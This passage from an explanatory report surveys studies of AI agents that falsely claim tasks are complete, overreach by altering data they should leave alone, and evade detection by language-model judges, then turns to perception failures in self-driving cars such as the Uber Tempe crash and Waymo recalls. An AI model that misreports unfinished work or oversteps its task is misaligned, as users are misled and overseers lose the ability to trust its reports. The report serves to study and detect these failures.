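| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 | 15.2 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 58 |
| *Screenshots only* | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1 | 13.1 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 65 |

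On the changed sites, the Gemini and GPT agents that read pages as text declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished. The two text-based Claude agents declared only about 65% finished, but those declarations were no more reliable. The screenshot-only agents declared 38% to 51% finished.

Yin and colleagues sorted most of the failed runs into three classes. In a belief failure, the agent ended the run although a required change was missing. In an action failure, it never ended the run, usually because it kept repeating the same action. In overreach, it made the required changes but also altered data it should have left alone. Belief failures made up 75% of the sorted failures for the text-based agents. For the screenshot-only agents, they made up 42% and action failures made up 57%.

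The sorting does not show that every "belief failure" involved a false belief. An agent that marked four of the five invoice emails and stopped would fall into this class, even if it had correctly perceived every click. An agent can also end a run by admitting that it could not finish. Identifying the most common type in this class, "misleading success", depended on searching the agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved", "done" or "completed", which an agent may write without having seen any false message.

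The percentages also leave out 432 failed runs that fitted none of the rules, about 250 of them from the text-based Claude agents. If those runs are included, belief failures account for about two-thirds of the text-based agents' failures instead of three-quarters.

People coped much better with the same changes. On a subset of 140 tasks, they passed 76.4% on the unmodified sites and 66.4% on the changed ones at their first attempt. When they repeated the task immediately, they passed 80.7% and 75.0%. The changes slowed them only slightly, raising the median time for a first attempt from 76 to 82 seconds.

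### Why agents skip the second look

Agents probably assume that an action worked partly because the request and the plan make a report of success a likely continuation, as they do when a tool returns an empty result. On ordinary websites such a report is usually true, so a model has little reason to learn otherwise.

There is some indirect evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a tool's result of 492 as 491, which shows that an expectation can outweigh an observation. The forged-success runs are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have stopped because it expected the return to go through, or simply because it trusted the reply, as an agent with no expectation would also have done. An experiment could separate these explanations by making the same action fail every time and changing only whether the reply is a success message, an empty result or an error. Kraishan's comparison of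 explicit errors with altered values comes closest to this and suggests that the form of the reply matters.

Another possible reason is cost. Each check takes another model call, another tool call and several seconds. Let $p$ be the chance that an action failed despite a success message, $L$ the loss if nobody notices, and $c$ the cost of looking again. A check is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose that one success message in a thousand is false and a check costs one cent. Checking then saves money on average whenever an unnoticed failure would cost more than $10. That is true of most refunds and bookings, but probably not of starring an email.

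The browser experiment is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that agents skip checks because they are running out of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 35 steps left when it stopped, and most of the text-based agents ended almost every run themselves. Yin and colleagues conclude that a longer step budget is unlikely to help these agents and that rereading the website before finishing is more promising. Agents could still have learned during training to use few steps, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether they did.

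Reinforcement learning may also reward finishing more directly. A model attempts many tasks, and a scoring program rewards the successful attempts. If the practice websites always work, checking whether an action worked never improves the score, and it lowers the score if extra steps are penalized. If the scorer relies on the model's final message instead of the environment state, it can reward a false claim of success.

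This mechanism is plausible, but the browser experiment doesn't test it. A test would train the same model with and without unreliable websites and compare how often it checks whether its actions worked. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 on impossible tasks gives some indirect support, because GPT-5 was much less likely than o3 to answer questions about missing images. But the two models differ in many other ways, and noticing a missing image isn't the same skill as checking an order. Yin and colleagues suggest training agents on altered websites like theirs, which would be a more direct test.

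Agents do not always stop at the first sign of success. In tasks where the usual path was blocked and the agent had to back up and try another, five of the six text-based agents took more steps on failed runs than on successful ones. Across all six, failed runs were 2.4 steps longer on average. Yin and colleagues interpret this as the agents trying to recover and failing.

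## How often do agents report a finished task that is not finished?

An agent that does not check the results of its actions usually ends its run by telling the user that the task is done. The measured rate of false reports depends on the tasks, the model, and whether researchers divide the number of false reports by the number of failed runs, all runs, or runs in which the agent claimed to have finished. For the same set of runs, these rates can differ by a factor of six.

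### Customer-service agents

Advani's June 2026 study, which describes the airline agent and its imaginary $686 refund, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The runs cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each run, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required.

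The agents failed 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 616 of these and admitted failure or handed the customer to a human in 753. The other 361 were unclear. The agents falsely claimed success in 36% of failed runs, but in only about 6% of all runs because they completed 82% of the tasks.

Advani labelled the failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "unable to" and a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. A message with phrases of both kinds, or neither, was labelled unclear. A person read 200 of the runs and agreed with the label in 91.5% of them.

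This method can count a true claim as false when the agent has taken the wrong action. Suppose the airline's rules forbid cancelling a certain booking, and the agent cancels it anyway. The database is then wrong, so the run fails, and the message "your booking has been cancelled" counts as a false success even though it is true. The 36% may include some runs like this. Some of the unclear messages, though, may have contained false claims.

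False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% (15 runs) in the telephone tasks, where agents admitted failure in 79% of failures. Advani suggests the share is lower there because the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state, so the agent is more likely to hear that a fix has not worked. This is only a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one set of tasks of this kind and it differs from the others in further ways. The set phrases may also suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if every unclear telephone run were a false success, the share would be only 21%.

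The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its private reasoning before a false success, Qwen inferred that the requested action should have worked instead of checking the environment, and then turned to informing the customer.

### The 75.8% figure

Advani reports a much higher rate, 75.8%, for a second benchmark called AppWorld. Its agents use simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Each agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so the label doesn't depend on the wording of a message.

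However, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which were about two years old or more when the study came out. The 75.8% also comes from a filtered set. Two of the four agent designs never wrote any status except "success", so Advani excluded them, along with runs in which the agent wrote no status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent reported success.

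The false success rate falls to 41% when calculated over all 3,510 runs of the two remaining designs, including those without a status. That is still far above the 6% in tau2-bench, mainly because these models failed most of their tasks. About 71% of their 2,014 success reports were false.

When agents failed a task and stated an outcome, they falsely claimed success 88% of the time on the easiest tasks and 70% of the time on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. This suggests that the agents claiming success stopped early.

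### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Companies often monitor agents by asking another language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five different prompts on 295 tau2-bench runs. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.0.

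The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. It scored 0.63 when given the task specification, including the list of expected actions. This is poor, since a careful reader could have compared that list with the tool calls in the transcript.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, they scored transcripts with confident completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. An agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund writes the same kind of closing message as one that did issue it.

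Much simpler programs did better. One counted words and pairs of words in the transcript, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and fed the counts to a standard statistical classifier. It scored 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because Advani trained the classifiers on thousands of runs from the same benchmark with known outcomes, so they could learn which phrases and tool responses go with failure there. Scores hardly fell when Advani removed the closing message from the training text, so the classifiers were not just rediscovering the phrases that defined the labels. But they did learn the vocabulary of one business, and the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse.

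Another of the study's comparisons is weaker than it looks. Reviewing the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious reportedly catches 72% of the false successes when the classifier does the ranking, and only 13% when the best judge does. But the published precision figures imply that the two ranked different sets of runs, with false successes making up about 7% of the classifier's set and about 45% of the judge's. Reviewing 10% of the judge's set could catch at most 22% of its false successes, so even a perfect judge would have scored far below 72%.

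The AppWorld test has a different problem. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, but the agent failed in all 200 runs, so the right answer was always no. The agent falsely reported success in half of the runs and reported honestly in the other half. The best score, 0.54, means that the judge couldn't tell the two halves apart, but that judge may still have answered correctly every time. The tau2-bench gap between 0.64 and 0.85 does not have these problems.

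### Failures the agent could have seen

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer agents on physical tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms through 13 different sets of commands. The 30 tasks ranged from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to inserting a graphics card. The agents received camera images, depth measurements and the robot's own position readings.

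An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran out of turns or time. Reaching the goal did not end it. A separate program scored the physical outcome without showing the agent the result, so these agents had no success message to mislead them, unlike the browser agents that received a forged success response.

Claude Code claimed to have finished the task in 94.6% of episodes, and Codex did so in 91.8%. Among failed episodes, 82.1% of Claude Code's and 70.9% of Codex's ended with that claim. The table gives these results, and those of the two customer-service and app studies, on all three bases. Most figures in the last two columns are this report's calculations from the published counts and rates.

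| Runs | False claims as a share of failed runs (%) | Share of all runs (%) | Share of completion claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and shop | 47 | 10 | At least 12 |
| tau2-bench, telephone | 3 | 0.4 | At least 0.4 |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76 | 41 | 71 |
| RUIBench, Claude Code | 82 | 25 | 26 |
| RUIBench, Codex | 71 | 20 | 22 |

The tau2-bench figures in the last column rest on the assumption that every successful run also ended with a claim of completion. If some did not, the true share is higher. The AppWorld figure in the first column covers only failures in which the agent wrote a status.

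The share of failures that end in a false completion claim can rise while the total number of false claims falls. In one RUIBench comparison, the agent either sent one command at a time or wrote short programs that combined several commands. With programs, the share of failures that ended in a completion claim rose from 71% to 86%, but the agent failed less often, so false claims fell from about 27 to 19 in 90 episodes.

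Bai and colleagues then checked whether the failures were visible. For 23 of the tasks, they gave a judge model with no memory of the run only the final images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex and its judge used the same underlying model, so in most cases that model could see the failure when asked directly. These rates cover only false claims. A judge that called every episode a failure would score 100%, so the strength of this evidence also depends on how often the judge mistakes real successes for failures.

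Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without taking another observation first, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims this way. After writing a program that had a real robot arm place three dominoes without checking their spacing, Claude Code wrongly declared the task complete.

### Feedback on single actions

One remedy is to tell the agent when an action fails. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each attempt to grasp or place an object. The checks agreed with human labels 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements. One version reported failures to the agent, and another also retried the action.

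Without checks, the agent claimed completion in 14 of 16 failed episodes (87.5%). Reporting failed actions lowered the rate to 13 of 16 (81.2%), and adding retries lowered it to 15 of 20 (75.0%). Each version ran for only 60 episodes, and the number of false claims barely changed. The retries recovered a failed grasp in only 2 of 32 attempts.

A task can fail even if every grasp and placement succeeds. For example, all the dominoes may be standing but too far apart for one to knock over the next. Checking each action separately cannot detect this failure.

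### Reports in everyday work

The studies above measure benchmark runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) looks at real sessions between developers and coding agents. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers chose to share from public projects.

The researchers sampled 500 sessions and obtained 435 usable reports, each an agent's description of work it had just done. One author checked the claims in each report against the session record, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it showed. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more such claims.

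The 37% figure includes false reports of a finished task, but also miscounted files, results credited to the wrong version of a program, and unsupported explanations of a bug. These other errors can occur in reports on tasks that the agent completed, so the rate of false completion must be lower than 37%. Yang and colleagues do not give that rate separately for this sample.

In a different set of 339 claims, which agents admitted were wrong after developers challenged them, 69% overstated success. Because this set contains only errors that a developer noticed, it may not represent errors in general.

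Many of these false reports followed real work. In one case, an agent asked to update a pull request merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request did not change. Gemini CLI's file moves probably also took effect in the wrong place.

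In another case, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The new version had not started. The health check result was accurate, but it was for the previous version, so opening it would not have given the agent the new version's status.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. The recorded time excludes time users spent reading and checking for themselves.

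Yang and colleagues also tested language-model judges, which did far better than those on tau2-bench. GPT-6 Astra caught 59.7% of unfaithful claims when it was given each report, the preceding record and a simple request to find such claims. It caught 87.0% when it followed a procedure based on the researchers' categories of error, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Judging by these scores, about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful.

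The judge was a newer model than any in Advani's study, and it checked individual claims instead of rating a whole run. Either difference could explain the improvement. The same team defined the error categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, and it acknowledges that the labels and the detector may share errors.

### What users complain about

Users describe the same problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for accounts of agents that had not carried out a task as the user expected. The search found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. In 679 instances (10.3%), the agent said it had done something it had not, the fourth most common of 23 types of complaint. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had.

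The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false reports. Mittal and colleagues warn against reading it that way because people post about unusual or frustrating experiences. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the types of failure these users had encountered most often differed from the most common types on Reddit.

The survey suggests that complaints undercount false reports. Participants rated the types of failure they considered most serious as the hardest to notice, and these included agents reporting actions they never took. A user who trusts a false report has no reason to complain until the missing work causes trouble.

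### Misjudged state or default report?

An agent that falsely reports success may have misperceived the environment and accurately reported what it believes, or it may end a run with "task complete" whatever evidence it has received. Better information should prevent the error in the first case, but the agent may ignore that information in the second.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores an agent's work and its final report separately. The agent moves through a simulated house and receives one first-person image per step, with no message about whether its actions worked. It must end by reporting an outcome, such as whether it succeeded or whether a lamp is on. A program then compares the report with the true state of the house.

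The researchers ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes and analysed ten in detail. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a report that contradicted the true state, GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. Other models reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported anything in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around the house until its steps ran out.

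For each of the ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object. An agent might mistake an unlit lamp for a lit one, or it might report success as a way to leave the task. Chen and colleagues say the result fits both explanations and that their data cannot separate them, because they recorded only what the agents did.

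Some of the other results are better explained by misjudgement. In one group of tasks, the agent had to report whether an object was on or off, or open or closed, so a habit of reporting success could not have produced the errors. GPT-5.4 met the condition in 92.8% of these episodes, but both met it and reported correctly in only 72.0%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 73.6% and 45.6%. Some of the shortfall may come from missing reports, and a model could also have a habit of answering "off".

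The effect of feedback differed by model. Chen and colleagues reran the episodes with two extra signals, which indicated when an object was out of reach or the agent's path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so its reports depended partly on evidence. But the share of tasks it both completed and reported correctly rose by less than one point, and it ran out of steps more often. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points, which looks more like reporting success by default, although the signals did not indicate whether the task was complete.

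The RUIBench results are also closer to a default report, at least for Codex. The underlying model could usually recognise the failure from images it had already received, so poor perception explains few of the false claims. The two AppWorld designs that never wrote "fail" are a clearer example, since their status carried no information about the outcome.

The two readings may describe much the same process. If the plan already makes a report of success the likely continuation, the agent may have only that expectation to go on when it reports. Qwen's reasoning about why an action should have worked fits this account, as does Codex's tendency to claim completion without checking again.

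Researchers could test this more directly by pausing the agent just before its final report and asking it to describe the relevant part of the environment. If the agent said a lamp was on when it was off, it would have misjudged the state. If it correctly said the lamp was off and then reported success, it would be either reporting success by default or knowingly making a false statement. The question might prompt the agent to look more carefully, so the researchers would also need to compare its final reports with those from runs without the pause.

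## How do driving systems misperceive the road?

Researchers who see only an agent's output often can't tell whether it misjudged a lamp or reported success by default. A driving system built in separate stages can log how it labelled each object and where it expected the object to go. Investigators compared such a log with what was on the road after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

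### The Tempe crash

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with cameras, radar and lidar. It was following a fixed test route at night, on a lit street, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

This timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

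| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
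| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software kept detecting an object there until the crash, but it misjudged what she was and where she was going.

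Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started a new track. Without a history, it usually treated the object as stationary. If the label then stayed the same, the software predicted a path from the new track and a goal that depended on the label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so until 1.2 seconds before impact, any movement it predicted for her was along the lane beside the car instead of across the car's path. The software gave an object labelled "other" no goal and ignored it unless it was directly in the way.

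The label "bicycle" was nearly right, since she was pushing one, but it led the system to assume the wrong kind of movement. The new tracks were also very short. A person walking at normal speed covers less than half a metre in the 0.3 seconds between the readings at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds, which may have been too little to show that she was moving sideways.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it kept detecting and labelling them as a pedestrian, so it would probably have predicted hers if it had labelled her correctly and consistently. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

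### Why recognising the danger late mattered

Uber had limited the software's braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By this report's calculation, the car needed about 40 metres to stop under those limits. It had roughly 50 metres left when the software first labelled her a bicycle, but only about 22 metres when the software recognised the emergency.

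The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. When the second ended, the software still could not avoid the crash within its limits, so it did not brake hard. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The car was doing 39 mph just before impact, having already slowed somewhat for a planned right turn.

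The car could have braked harder. Police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it would have stopped in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact might not have prevented the collision, because brakes take time to act, but it would have reduced the speed considerably.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so these are best-case results.

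According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this version would have identified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied, and the new version included other changes.

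### The operator and the probable cause

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, not the software. It attributed that failure to her personal phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and looked up about 1 second before impact. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

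The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk and supervising its operators poorly, and by failing to guard against their growing complacency. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was lax.

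The software's errors were still necessary for the crash, since a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left room to stop. But Uber expected the software it was testing to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. The NTSB's finding concerns the failure of that safeguard.

### Three other kinds of error

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a semitrailer truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the car's steering and speed. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking responded, and the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath it, killing the Tesla's driver.

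After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path, Tesla suggested that the system had not detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB's 2017 report found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing truck, and that it did not identify this one. Emergency braking systems of that period mainly dealt with the rear of a vehicle ahead, so a clearer image might not have helped. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation.

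In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise reported in its recall filing that the software then mistook the collision for a side impact and so tried to pull over out of traffic. Staying still would have been safer, but the car drove forward with the woman beneath it and, according to Quartz, dragged her 20 feet.

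Two cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 because of a prediction failure. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo came up from behind and hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup a few minutes later.

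Waymo's software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Two Waymo cars hit a towed pickup, and nobody was hurt. The software apparently predicted that the pickup would move as its orientation suggested, although the tow truck determined where it went. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, whereas a second human driver might well have avoided the pickup. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which Waymo had already updated.

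Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June 2024 after one of its cars, pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, hit a wooden utility pole that it had detected but misjudged. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes the collision partly to the "low damage score" that the perception system gave the pole, presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface. Waymo changed the software and the map.

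### How engineers measure perception

To test a perception stack, engineers record sensor data and label every relevant object by hand. They then run the software on the recording and match each detection to a labelled object, usually by how closely the two positions agree. This shows four kinds of error:

- *Missed object*: a labelled object has no matching detection.
- *False detection*: the software reports an object where there is none.
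- *Wrong class*: the software finds the object but gives it the wrong type.
- *Lost track*: the software stops following an object, or begins a new track for it as if it were a different object.

Two basic scores summarise the first two. Let $TP$ be the number of correct detections, $FN$ the number of missed objects and $FP$ the number of false detections. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

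Recall is the share of real objects that the software detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection, and engineers choose the lowest score to accept. Lowering this threshold usually reduces missed objects but increases false detections.

Recall also depends on whether the software must classify an object correctly for the detection to count. In Tempe, the software detected the woman for almost the entire 5.6 seconds, so its recall would have been close to 100% if any detection counted, but zero if the software had to classify her as a pedestrian.

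Engineers often combine misses, false detections and lost tracks into a single measure called multiple object tracking accuracy, or MOTA:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDS}{GT}.$$

$IDS$ is the number of times the software gives the same object a new identity, and $GT$ is the number of labelled objects, summed over all frames. Suppose a system works at ten frames a second and detects a pedestrian in all 56 frames over 5.6 seconds, but starts a new track eight times. If the test ignores object class and there are no other errors, the score is $1 - 8/56$, or about 86%. That score is fairly high, even though the broken tracks could make it impossible to predict where she is going.

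An average also gives a parked car far from the road the same weight as a person in the self-driving car's lane. A better safety test would check whether each error would have changed the driving, for instance by delaying braking. That depends on the planning software as well as the detector.

### False detections and needless braking

A system that brakes for every possible obstacle will sometimes brake when nothing is there. Suppose it falsely detects an obstacle in one frame out of 10,000. At ten frames a second, that would be about 3.6 false detections an hour. Braking suddenly for one of them on a fast road could cause a rear-end crash.

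One remedy is to wait until the obstacle appears in several frames in a row. This removes brief errors, but a shadow or reflection may cause the same error in every frame, and the car keeps moving during the wait. At 44 mph, it travels almost 20 metres in a second.

Uber's one-second suppression of braking was a remedy of this kind. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". The delay also postponed braking when the hazard was real. Uber removed it after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs only about a third of the braking distance it needs at 44 mph, so it can react later.

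Needless braking has also led to complaints about cars already on sale. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles. The agency closed it on 2 July 2026, citing low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A finding of low hazard doesn't show that the cars perceived the road accurately.

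### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo has the strongest evidence of low crash rates among the systems discussed here. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported Waymo's claim that it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. NPR added that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reported that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

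These figures count only crashes, so they leave out perception errors that did no harm. Several of Waymo's recent problems were errors of this kind, and regulators learned of them from video, schools or incident reports.

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covering 3,871 vehicles, attributes such incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It is therefore unclear how much perception contributed compared with the choice between hazards.

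The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports another recall over eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The recall seems to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then halted freeway driving across the US. As of 20 November, it had reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

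Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

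Waymo recalled cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features that Waymo built in to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which suggests a decision error, not a failure to see the bus. A May 2026 recall is a clearer example, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed but did not stop.

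On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus violations had happened after Waymo said it had fixed the fault, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

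### Tesla's record in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is harder to assess because a human driver must supervise it. Tesla publishes its own figures for the distance its cars travel between crashes, but a long distance may be due to drivers correcting the software in time, or to the kinds of road where people choose to use it. Waymo's driverless cars have no driver on board to correct the software, so the two companies' crash rates measure different things.

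The main federal investigation of Tesla's perception concerns poor visibility. FSD relies only on cameras, as Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. When sun glare, fog or dust degrades the image, a separate function is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found other crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

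A driving system can fail to perceive the road, and it can also fail to detect that its cameras can no longer see it. The second failure may be more dangerous, because a driver who receives no warning has little reason to take over. Tesla began work on an update to the warning function in June 2024, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

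On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The agency said it would examine the updated warning function and six more recent incidents that may be related.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes a separate investigation, opened that year, into whether FSD can detect and respond properly to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. NHTSA cited four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Such reports don't show whether the software misread the markings or read them correctly and chose the wrong manoeuvre.

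The count of low-visibility crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

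## How closely do agents' errors match sensor and classification errors in driving?

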